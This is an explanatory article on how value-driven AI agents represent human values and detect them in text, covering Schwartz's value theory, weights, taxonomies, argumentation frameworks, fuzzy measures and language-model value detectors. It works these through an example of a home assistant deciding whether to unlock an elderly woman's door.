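# How autonomous agents represent and detect human values and use them to decide

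## What is a value-driven agent?

A value-driven agent is a software system or robot that chooses its actions by how well they fit an explicit set of human values. A value is a broad and lasting idea of what is desirable, such as security, fairness or independence. Computer scientists build such agents so that a machine acting for someone can take account of what that person cares about, even in situations its instructions don't cover.

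A home assistant controls the front door of an 84-year-old woman who lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. At dusk, with ice on the pavement, she asks it to unlock the door so that she can walk to the shop. Unlocking the door *promotes* (serves) her independence and *demotes* (works against) her safety. Keeping it locked does the reverse. The assistant could also unlock the door and ring her daughter if she is not back within an hour, which would make her somewhat safer but slightly less free. The right choice depends on her value system, meaning the priorities she gives to her values, so facts about the ice and her health cannot settle it alone. A neighbour with the same risk of falling might want the opposite.

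### Values, goals, preferences, rules and rewards

Many of these agents use a concept of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. People feel strongly about their values, use them to judge actions and events, and rank them against one another.

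A goal is narrower than a value. The woman's goal is to come home with milk. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013), a survey of computer models of argument, separates the two in a pattern of reasoning: in the current circumstances, the agent should perform an action that will bring about new circumstances, realise a goal and promote a value. Here the action is unlocking the door, the goal is getting milk and the value is independence. A grocery delivery would realise the same goal without promoting her independence, but an agent that represented only the goal would treat the two plans as equal.

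A preference ranks outcomes, and values are the reasons for the ranking. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, gives the example of two house buyers who both want fun from a house. For one, fun means living in the centre of town, and for the other, being close to nature. They share a value but disagree about what it consists of, so they prefer different houses. The distinction between values and preferences is not sharp, though, because the paper's formal model defines a value as itself an ordering of outcomes in one respect, such as from least safe to safest. A person's overall preference combines several of these orderings.

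Rules name particular actions, as in "keep the door locked after dark". Atkinson and Wyner recount an argument by Donald Berman and Carole Hafner that a program for reasoning about court cases needs the purposes behind legal rules, because those purposes explain why one rule should take precedence when two conflict. In a well-known set of cases about wild animals, the purposes included protecting property owners and protecting free competition. An agent would likewise need to know the purpose of the door rule to decide whether to unlock the door during a fire. Compliance with rules can also be a value in its own right, and Schwartz's list includes it.

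A reward is a number that a learning system receives in training and learns to increase. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. Many different reward functions can also explain the same behaviour. If the daughter praises the assistant whenever the door stays shut, the learned reward might track her mother's safety or the heating bill, and no one could tell which from the number.

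### Schwartz's theory of basic values

A value theory is a list of values with definitions and stated relations between them. In 1992, Schwartz published a theory of ten values, which he derived from three demands of human life: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items that they thought the list had missed, but no further basic value emerged.

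| Group | Value (1992) | Central aim | Refined values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
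| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Security–personal, security–societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition, humility |
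| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Benevolence–dependability, benevolence–caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

The rows roughly follow the order of a circle, with the last row next to the first. Schwartz placed the values by what happens when people act on them. Pursuing personal success, for example, often goes well with seeking power but gets in the way of helping others. Seeking novelty weakens old customs. Neighbouring values on the circle therefore share a motive, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The two broad oppositions are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. People everywhere experience both, according to Schwartz (2022).

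The woman at the door faces a conflict between openness and conservation. In the refined list, her wish to go out falls under self-direction–action (the freedom to determine one's own actions), and the danger falls under security–personal (safety in one's immediate surroundings). According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, a single act can promote neighbouring values but not opposing ones at the same time. That may hold for single acts, but a plan with several steps, such as unlocking the door and then checking on her, can serve both values a little. An agent that took the circle of values too literally would not look for such a plan.

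In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the circle of values more finely, expanding the list from ten to nineteen. Schwartz had always described the circle as a continuum and had called his own divisions arbitrary, so a researcher can work with all nineteen values, the original ten or just the four groups. Finer divisions sometimes predict better. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued stability in society tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, but concern for personal safety did not predict this expectation. Similarly, a home assistant with a single label for security would not distinguish a resident's safety from public order. The new list also adds face (protecting one's public image), on the border between power and security, and humility, on the border between conservation and self-transcendence.

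Support for the circle is broad but has some weaknesses. The 2012 study surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them university students, and found the nineteen values distinguishable and largely in the predicted order. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, describe a later test on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups that also found the circle. Their own survey of 9,590 people in China confirmed its general shape but put some values in different places. It also showed that questionnaires measure some values less reliably than others. Cronbach's alpha, a score for how consistently people answer the questions about one value, should by convention reach about 0.70. It was 0.81 for universalism–nature but 0.47 for humility, so a designer who adopts all nineteen values includes some that are poorly measured.

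A designer also cannot judge the strength of a conflict from the diagram. Schwartz and colleagues warn that values directly opposite each other on the circle do not necessarily conflict most strongly. They expected self-direction–action to conflict strongly with conformity–rules, which would suggest that a flat rule about the door might bother the woman more than a warning about the ice.

The main alternative to Schwartz's theory is Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. It began with five concerns on which cultures build their moralities: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution), making six. Other writers add liberty to the original five instead,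 so "the six foundations" can mean either list. Because the theory covers judgements of right and wrong, it leaves out pleasure, novelty and ambition, which matter in many ordinary choices. It also fits the case of the front door awkwardly, because safety belongs under care but independence has an obvious place only in the version with liberty. Schwartz's theory is also more common in cross-cultural work on personality. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* counted 34 articles that used it and 10 that used moral foundations.

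Some designers take a short list of values from the field where the agent will work instead of using general theories. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, describes a project with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that uses four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

### From values to action

Whichever list the designer picks, the agent has to go through the same steps. The first is representation, putting values into a form that a program can use, which takes more than a label such as "fairness". *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) gives the example of a mutual-aid community where fairness could mean that nobody asks for more help than they have volunteered, a condition that software can check. For the home assistant, personal security might mean that the woman does not fall and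 can reach a phone. Representation also covers her priorities, usually as weights, which are numbers that measure how much each value matters to her.

The next step is value detection, in which the agent works out which values each option promotes or demotes, and perhaps how strongly. It then weighs those effects by the woman's priorities to give each option a fit score, which measures how well the option matches her value system. The agent can take the option with the best score, or reject them all if every one works against what she cares about. A mistake early in the sequence makes the later steps unreliable, so even perfect knowledge of her priorities won't help an agent that has missed the ice.

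The last step is to adapt. In July, when the pavements are dry, an agent with the same weights should open the door without fuss. The weights can also change. Schwartz reports that people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more, and that people who live through economic hardship come to value security more. If an agent's weights stay fixed, they will gradually stop matching its owner's values.

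Osman's definition also requires a value-aware system to explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of the person's value system. Explicit values make this feasible because the agent can report which value determined its decision, but Osman concedes that research on such explanations remains underdeveloped.

### Explicit and implicit values

In most general-purpose agents now in wide use, values are instead implicit in the training. Each agent is built around a language model, which has learned from a vast body of text and from people's ratings of its answers. Software called a harness gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, observe that tuning a language model on human feedback implicitly aggregates the values and preferences of many people. The result may suit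 this woman badly even if it suits the average rater well. It also contains no entry for "independence" that she or her daughter could look up and change.

An explicit component has such an entry, but somebody must choose and define the values, and both papers by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues stress how hard that is to do by hand. Computing with explicit values also simplifies how people make judgements, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, citing Haidt's view that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements. Designers can combine the two approaches by letting a language model read the situation and leaving the choice to an explicit component. A language model with a list of values in its instructions is a borderline case because anyone can read the list, but how the model gets from the list to an action still depends on its training.

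### Where the idea came from

The idea of giving programs explicit values is older than today's language models. Trevor Bench-Capon introduced value-based argumentation frameworks in 2002. In these frameworks, an attack on an argument can fail if the audience ranks the value behind that argument above the value behind the attack, so two audiences can accept the same facts and reach different conclusions. Around 2010, van der Weide and colleagues applied this to practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, and gave agents a way to argue about what a value means. Work under the name "value awareness" increased in 2023, when Osman and d'Inverno released their framework and a first workshop on value engineering in AI took place in Kraków.

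*On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) described the standard design of the time, in which the agent received a set of actions and a list of the values that each one promoted or demoted. A person had to decide beforehand which values each action affected, and the agent then weighed them. This works for a short, fixed list of actions. But twenty actions and nineteen values require 380 separate judgements, and the home assistant's possible actions change with the weather.

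In Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez's design, a language model detects the values in a written description of each option. They tried the design on simulated voters, and expected it to make agents more autonomous and to remove the bias of a human annotator. It does make agents more autonomous, because they can handle options that nobody labelled in advance. Bias is harder to remove, because the detector learned from text fragments that already had value labels, and any bias in those labels carries over into the agent. Someone or something also has to write the descriptions, and the wording can affect the result. "Let her go to the shop" may well get different labels from "let her walk to the shop on ice".

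## How can an agent represent values and their priority?

An agent may represent that an option promotes independence and demotes safety, but it also needs to represent how much each value matters to the person it acts for. It can use anything from a ranked list to a written account of what the person considers when deciding. Richer representations express more, but they take more work to fill in and require more assumptions to use.

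### Rankings and weights

A ranking lists values from most to least important. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes the Rokeach Values Survey of the 1970s, which asked people to rank 18 desirable end states and, separately, 18 desirable ways of behaving. Some value-driven agents also use rankings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a learning agent whose value system is a total order, meaning each value ranks above or below every other.

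A ranking is easy to read and to correct, but it doesn't show how much more one value matters than the next. An agent with only a ranking has to use a crude rule, such as comparing options on the top value and looking at the next one only to break ties. If the woman at the door puts independence first and safety second, the home assistant using that rule unlocks the door and never arranges to ring her daughter. The call would slightly reduce the woman's independence, and no gain in safety could make up for that.

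Weights represent how much more one value matters than another. Suppose independence has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, and the agent rates each option's effect on each value from −1 (strongly demotes) to 1 (strongly promotes). For each option, the agent multiplies each rating by that value's weight and adds up the results. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Independence | Safety | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Scores if independence weighs 0.5 to 0.8 |
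|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.52 |
| Unlock, ring daughter if late | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Keep locked | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.52 to −0.10 |

The plan with the phone call now wins narrowly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this kind of weighted sum to model each agent's value system. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a language model instead rates how strongly a text reflects each of Schwartz's values, from 1 to 6, and the system compares those ratings with the user's profile. Such ratings describe a person's outlook, but not the trade-offs they would accept. Someone who scores 6 on security and 3 on self-direction wouldn't necessarily give up two units of self-direction for one of security.

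Weights also look more exact than they are. López-García, Criado and Such (2026), in *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, object that designers usually fix the weights in advance, often by asking a panel of experts, which builds the panel's bias into every decision. They propose instead to compute the lowest and highest score each option can get across all permitted weights. The last column of the table gives these scores for the door. Keeping it locked scores lower than both other options at every permitted weight. The score ranges of those two overlap, and simple unlocking scores higher once independence has a weight above two thirds, so the agent knows it would need to ask her whether she gives independence that much weight. Somebody still has to choose the permitted range of weights, so the method reduces the designer's influence without removing it.

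A weight that an agent infers from someone's choices can be as ambiguous as a learned reward. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an inferred component can predict people's comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value.

### Taxonomies

Rankings and weights don't define safety or fairness for a program. In *A computational framework for human values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) define values with a taxonomy, a branching diagram that runs from abstract values down to conditions a program can check. Each item can have an importance, for example from −1 to 1, with negative numbers for things the holder detests.

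The mutual-aid community in their example uses an app called uHelp. Fairness there divides into balanced give and take, a balanced division of labour and fair reward. The designers might first define give and take by comparing a member's requests with the help that member has given. They might then notice that the app stops some people from asking for help because their offers are never picked, and add a second condition that counts offers instead. For the division of labour, the program measures how far the distribution of tasks is from even. Fair reward has no condition yet and stays abstract.

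Two communities can share this diagram and weight it differently. In the example, single mothers give 0.8 to the balance of requests and offers and 0.7 to an even spread of tasks. Volunteers who support older people give 0 to the balance and 0.9 to the even spread. The framework also separates a person's own taxonomy from what someone else believes it to be. A home assistant could therefore keep its guess about the woman's values apart from her daughter's guess, and correct either when she objects.

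To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply each condition's importance by how well the behaviour satisfies it, add the results and divide by the number of conditions. With importances of 1 and 0.5 and satisfaction of 0.5 and 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of conditions, adding a condition with importance 0.1 lowers the score to 0.35 even if the community satisfies it completely. Dividing by the total importance instead would raise the score from 0.63 to 0.66. The original formula can still compare options under one taxonomy, but its scores are hardly comparable across different taxonomies.

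The example also contains an error. As printed, the condition for balanced give and take holds when requests *exceed* offers, and satisfaction grows with the excess, which is the reverse of what the surrounding text describes. An agent built on that formula would favour people who take more than they give. A reader who checks the formula can find the mistake in a few minutes, which is an advantage over values encoded in a trained network. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to write the conditions, so most of the practical meaning of "fairness" depends on the engineers.

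### Arguments and audiences

Value-based argumentation stores reasons for and against an action, together with the value behind each reason. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* formally defines a framework with five parts: a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, a set of values, a function that gives every argument one value, and a set of audiences. An audience is an ordering of the values, and an attack fails when the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's.

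Bench-Capon works through a moral puzzle. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. There are four arguments:

- **A (life):** Hal may use another person's property to save his life.
- **B (property):** It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. This attacks A.
- **C (property):** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks B.
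- **D (life):** Hal should be free to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, so he owes no compensation. This attacks C.

If every attack succeeded, D would defeat C, leaving B to defeat A. Adding D, an argument in Hal's favour, would therefore make it wrong for him to take the insulin. Ranking the values prevents this. An audience that ranks life above property accepts A, B and D. It agrees that taking property is wrong, but this objection cannot defeat an argument based on saving a life, so Hal takes the insulin and pays nothing. An audience that ranks property above life accepts A, C and D, so Hal takes the insulin and owes Carla compensation.

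Both audiences accept A, which makes it *objectively acceptable* in Bench-Capon's terms. C is only *subjectively acceptable*, because its acceptance depends on how the audience ranks the values. This distinction is useful when an agent serves people who disagree. The woman and her daughter may rank independence and safety in opposite orders and still accept some of the same plans, and the agent can use the framework to find those plans without deciding whose ranking is right.

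Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, so that no preference, however strong, can override the evidence. If Carla has plenty of insulin, the argument that Hal endangers her life fails for every audience. Similarly, an audience that strongly values independence must still accept that there is ice.

For a single audience, a program can work out the accepted arguments quickly as long as arguments with the same value don't attack each other in a closed loop. Checking every possible audience is much harder, because each ordering of the values is a possible audience and ten values have 3,628,800 orderings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report in *Value-based Argumentation* that deciding whether any audience could accept an argument is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This may not matter much in practice, since many disputes involve only two or three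 values.

A more serious limitation is that the basic framework does not represent quantities. If life ranks above property, an argument about a ruinous loss of property cannot defeat an argument about a tiny risk to life. The basic framework also gives each argument only one value, although *preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends it to arguments that support several.

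### Weights for groups of values

A weighted sum treats each value's contribution as separate from the others. A *fuzzy measure* instead gives a weight to every group of values, so two values together can count for more or less than the sum of their separate weights. An agent can then use the Choquet integral to combine these weights with an option's effects.

Nineteen values form 524,288 possible groups, far too many for anyone to weight by hand. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez therefore calculate the group weights from nineteen individual weights and a rule for pairs. For values *a* and *b* with weights *w(a)* and *w(b)*, the rule is:

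*w(a, b) = w(a) + w(b) + c × w(a) × w(b)*

The interaction coefficient *c* depends on where the two values lie among the four broad groups on Schwartz's circle. It is −0.25 if they are in the same group, 0 if their groups are adjacent and +0.25 if their groups are opposite. For three or more values, the program adds the individual weights and the interaction term for every pair. Suppose self-direction–action weighs 0.6 for the woman, and each value in the table below weighs 0.5.

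| Paired with self-direction–action | Relation of their groups | Calculation | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Same | 1.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 | 1.025 |
| Achievement | Adjacent | 1.1 + 0 | 1.1 |
| Security–personal | Opposite | 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 | 1.175 |

These are the weights before normalisation, which rescales them so that the full set of nineteen values weighs 1.

The coefficient is negative for values in the same group because a person who cares about one probably cares about the others. Power and achievement overlap, for example, so counting both in full would count part of the same motive twice. For values from opposite groups, Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez argue that few agents would prefer both, so the pair should count for more than the sum of the two. The plan of unlocking the door and checking on the woman later would get this bonus if it promoted both her freedom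 and her safety.

The border values (hedonism, face and humility) each have a negative coefficient with values in both of their own groups and a positive one with values in the other two. Adding a value to a set must never lower a fuzzy measure, but negative coefficients can cause this. In a set with no opposing values, adding a value of weight *w* changes the total by *w* × (1 − 0.25 × *S*), where *S* is the combined weight of the values already in the set from the same group. The change is negative when *S* is above 4. Splitting ten values into nineteen makes this possible, so Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez require the parts of any original value, such as the two kinds of security, to weigh no more than 1 together. Even with this cap, adding face can lower the total for someone who weights almost everything at 1, because face has negative coefficients with two whole groups.

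Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez set the coefficients by assumption. They do not estimate 0.25 from surveys or people's choices, and their simulations do not vary it. The effect on one pair is modest, about 7 per cent in the example, but it accumulates over the 171 pairs of the nineteen values. The coefficients also ignore how far apart values are on the circle. Power and security are neighbours but belong to different groups, so their coefficient is 0, as if they had no motive in common.

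The argument for the bonus is weaker than the one for the penalty. Few people prize both freedom and safety, but that doesn't mean the pair matters more to someone who does. Options that serve opposing values may well deserve extra credit because they are hard to find, but that is a different justification and might call for a bonus of a different size. To estimate the coefficients, researchers would need to observe how people choose between options that serve the values singly and in pairs.

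### Written accounts of what people care about

Every form so far adds order, numbers or conditions to short labels, which research on aligning AI with human values often leaves undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed papers in the field and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Only 3% used "thick" descriptions, which describe a value together with the relationships and circumstances in which people act on it.

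In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for thick models of value over preferences and plain text. They object that a preference ranking looks the same whatever produced it. For example, a person who ranks career above relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure. They also object that plain text can express anything but has no structure to reason with. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" supports handing them over, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers.

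A thick model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values are right. It might require that a value fit a certain format, that it grew out of real situations, or that people can explain why it improves on an earlier one. In the most developed example, a language-model interviewer asks people what they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice. One question was how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a position, such as telling her not to have one because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they described something more specific, such as chances for her to consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

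The system writes each answer as a *values card*. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) combines the cards into a *moral graph*. Each link in the graph joins two cards and records which one participants judged wiser in a particular context. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

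A card for the woman at the door might record that she looks for chances to run her own errands and to talk to people who know her. From that card, an agent could infer why a grocery delivery is a poor substitute and that an offer to walk with her might be a good one. It could not infer either from "Independence: 0.6". But an agent cannot add or multiply cards as it can numbers. In practice, a language model has to judge whether an option fits the card, and that judgement is as hard to inspect as the model's other outputs. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working implementations.

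### The dispute over a single scale

Weighted sums, taxonomies and fuzzy measures all assume that enough of one value can make up for a loss of another. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have any common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) bases an argument against value-driven machines on this claim. When values conflict, several options usually remain that no alternative beats on every value, and the agent has to pick one. It can use weights, but these assume the common scale that Berlin rejected. It can pick arbitrarily, in which case values no longer guide the choice. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for an agent that makes many decisions. Written principles do not avoid the problem, because the agent must still decide which principle takes priority.

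*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines *parity*, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, as a relation between values that are comparable in significance but not measurable as better, worse or equal. Suppose the woman cannot decide between the walk and an evening at home. If the two were exactly equal for her, a slightly better film on television would make her choose the evening at home. If she still cannot decide, they were not equal, yet neither was better. Two scores cannot describe this, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

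The best reply is that the woman does decide, most evenings, whether to go out. A weight can record how she trades freedom against safety without implying that they are the same kind of thing. This answers Berlin's objection fairly well, but it is less convincing against parity, where she may have no settled trade-off to record. A range of weights handles parity better. The agent can act when one option wins at every weight in the range, and treat the choice as hard when the winner depends on the weight.

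Researchers also disagree about what an agent should do when it faces a hard choice. Chang holds that it should stop and wait for a human. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) partly disagrees, arguing that picking arbitrarily is sometimes permissible. In the front door example, the door stays locked while the assistant waits, so a designer who tells it to stop and ask has in effect given safety priority until the question is settled. Where several people have a stake, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* treats the choice as political because those people differ in interests and power. For example, if the daughter controls the settings, her mother's difficulty may never come up.

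### Universal lists and local settings

The fuzzy measure works only with Schwartz's values, and many other designs borrow his list. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that a very general account of values often does not suit a particular problem, and that researchers in value-based argumentation still commonly choose values case by case. Evidence from real conversations partly supports them. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed to users. Prominent ones included logical coherence and strategic thinking, which few standard lists cover. But all of Schwartz's values seemed to have an equivalent among the 3,307, so his list looks incomplete for this setting but not wrong.

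Starting from data or from a longer list creates other problems. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) notes that values extracted from large bodies of text can reproduce the cultural and social biases in that text. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of language models on everyday dilemmas, relies on experts instead and has 158 value concepts in four levels. It groups equality with the rule of law under social order, whereas Schwartz places equality under universalism. Fuzzy measures built on these two schemes would give different weights to the same pair of values.

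The strongest argument for a general theory is that it specifies how values relate to each other. A hospital can run an agent on the four principles of medical ethics, but no circle shows which of them oppose each other, so there is no theoretical basis for the interaction coefficients. A general list also lets an agent compare two people's values or apply one person's priorities in a new setting. The sensible arrangement is probably a taxonomy with general labels at the top and local conditions underneath. Safety can then have different conditions on an icy pavement and in a kitchen while keeping the same label and the same relations to other values.

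### Outcomes and duties

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that work on value awareness relies far more on consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with a good outcome, than on any other ethical theory. Suppose the home assistant falsely tells the woman that the lock is jammed, so she stays in, does not fall and does not feel overruled. An agent that counts only falls and complaints would rate this lie above an honest refusal, but most people would say that the assistant has wronged her whether or not she finds out. Edelman and colleagues add that people often ask what is appropriate to their role, or what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, and that such thinking is hard to reduce to preferences over outcomes.

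A defender of scoring can reply that a score can cover conduct as well as end states. Osman and d'Inverno assess how an entity behaves, and the psychological definition they follow includes both desirable conduct and desirable results. An engineer could add the condition "the assistant has told her the truth" and give it great importance.

That repairs the example, but a large enough gain in safety would still outweigh the lie. If honesty is a duty, the agent should discard dishonest options before it scores the rest. Value-based argumentation can get a similar result by ranking honesty first, because it uses no quantities that would let another value outweigh it. Researchers in machine ethics have also had programs learn duties from examples of preferred actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the resulting principles may not correspond to actual human values, and that the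 method assumes everyone has the same preferences. It would therefore treat a woman who minds a white lie the same as a neighbour who does not.

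## How do language models detect values in a text or a situation?

The scores for the front door came from invented numbers for how far each option promotes or demotes independence and safety. A working agent instead needs a detector, a program that takes a written description and returns the values at stake. Researchers built most of today's detectors to study arguments, news and social media posts, so the detectors' test scores measure how well they label those texts and are only indirect evidence of how well they would label an agent's options.

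### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest detectors count words. The personal values dictionary, which psychologists published in 2020, lists words that go with each of Schwartz's values, and a program counts how often they occur in a text. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. A schoolchild writes about handing found money to a police officer and about a friendly classmate whose goal is to become a pilot. The program counts "money" towards power, "friendly" towards benevolence and "goal" towards self-direction. But handing over money hardly shows a desire for power, and the goal belongs to the classmate. The child also hopes to do well in the next exam, which suggests achievement, but the program misses this because the sentence contains none of the dictionary's achievement words.

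Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. People label a set of texts with values, and training adjusts a fairly small language model until its labels resemble theirs. Much of the data comes from two contests called ValueEval. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* (2023) describes the first, in which a program received an argument and a value category and had to decide whether the argument drew on that value. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2024) describes the collection of 9,324 arguments, from sources that include religious texts, newspaper editorials and political debates. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 narrow values. The usual test groups these into 20 categories, Schwartz's 19 refined values plus objectivity.

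The second contest moved from arguments to single sentences. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) set two tasks, finding the values that each sentence refers to and deciding whether the sentence attains or constrains each one. The second task is close to what an agent must do to judge whether an option promotes or demotes a value. The sentences come from news articles and political manifestos. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, count about 74,000 of them and find that roughly half have no value label.

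The contests score programs by how well their labels match the human ones. Suppose that human readers attach 20 value labels to a set of 100 sentences. A detector attaches 40 labels to the same sentences, and 10 of them match. Its *precision* is the share of its labels that are correct, 10/40 or 25%. Its *recall* is the share of the human labels that it found, 10/20 or 50%. The *F1 score* combines the two:

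*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Here F1 is 0.33. F1 stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a program cannot score well by labelling everything. If the detector attached all nineteen values to every sentence, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be about 1% and its F1 about 0.02. *Micro F1* pools all the labels before calculating, so common values affect the score most. *Macro F1* averages the scores for each value, so humility counts as much as societal security, even though humility is far rarer.

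For the home assistant, low recall means overlooking a danger, and low precision means weighing considerations irrelevant to the choice. Missing the ice is probably the worse mistake on any one evening, but a detector with very low precision would raise so many false alarms that the ice would be hard to pick out.

### Prompted models

A trained classifier can detect only the values labelled in its training data. A hospital that wanted to use the four principles of medical ethics would need thousands of newly labelled texts. A large language model needs no new training, because the definitions of the values can go in its instructions, along with the text to label.

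Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *EAVIT* that models given the full definitions of Schwartz's values, which take up about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), tended to pick values near the beginning or end of the list. When asked about one value at a time, the models answered yes too often, more than 60% of the time. Telling them to reason step by step reduced this to 40%.

EAVIT pairs a small local model with a larger online one. The small model trains on labelled arguments to which another model has added brief explanations, and on about 8,000 generated examples, many of them for rare values. It then labels each new text five times. The system accepts the values that the small model names every time and rejects those it never names. The larger model decides the rest, so it needs definitions of only those values, on average 3.3 of the 20.

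On the 2023 test arguments, EAVIT reached an F1 of 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which larger model it used. The contest's best system had scored 0.56, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.52 when it received the full list in one prompt. EAVIT's prompts to the larger model were about a fifth as long. The small model alone scored 0.57, so much of the gain came from using the larger model on cases where the small model's answers varied. But EAVIT still has the main drawback of a trained classifier, because the small model needs labelled examples for each new list of values.

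Ye and colleagues propose generative psychometrics for values (GPV) as an alternative to counting words. One language model first breaks a text into short, self-contained statements, such as a child's wish to do well in an exam. A second model then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value, and how likely it is to support or oppose that value. If the statement is relevant and not neutral, its score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. If the child's wish had a 0.8 chance of supporting achievement and a 0.1 chance of opposing it, it would score 0.7.

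On 200 held-out statements, GPV's second model judged relevance correctly for 90.0% and support or opposition for 91.5%. These statements came from collections of questionnaire items, which psychologists write to express a particular value clearly, so ordinary prose is likely to be harder. Ye and colleagues also compared GPV with the personal values dictionary on 791 blogs. The two methods' results for the same broad group of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ye and colleagues count it in GPV's favour that the correlations were positive, but the correlations are so weak that the two methods cannot both be measuring bloggers' values well.

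GPV averages the scores of all the statements to produce a profile of the writer. Averaging could mislead an agent that scores plans, because a plan that first puts the woman in some danger and then makes her much safer could score near zero, like a plan that does not affect her safety.

### Value Lens, step by step

*Value Lens* (De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) describes a detector that uses prompted language models at every stage and needs no labelled examples. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (De la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) presents a more automated successor. Both detectors run three language models in sequence.

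The first model turns papers on a value theory into a specification. For each value, it writes a name, a description, the group the value belongs to, a set of tags and some examples. The tags for achievement include ambition, status and competitiveness, and one of the examples is getting a promotion. The tags for self-direction include independence and curiosity, and one of the examples is choosing one's own career path. In the 2025 version, human experts correct and expand the specification. The successor makes this expert review optional and updates the specification when someone adds new documents. In principle, the model would produce a detector for medical ethics if given papers on that subject, but both tests use only Schwartz's theory.

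The second model receives the specification and a text, and lists the values it finds. In an example from De la Cruz and colleagues, someone who once wanted to climb the corporate ladder now cares more about personal fulfilment than about titles or pay, and thinks of success as balance and happiness. The model lists achievement, citing the old goal, and self-direction, citing fulfilment and balance.

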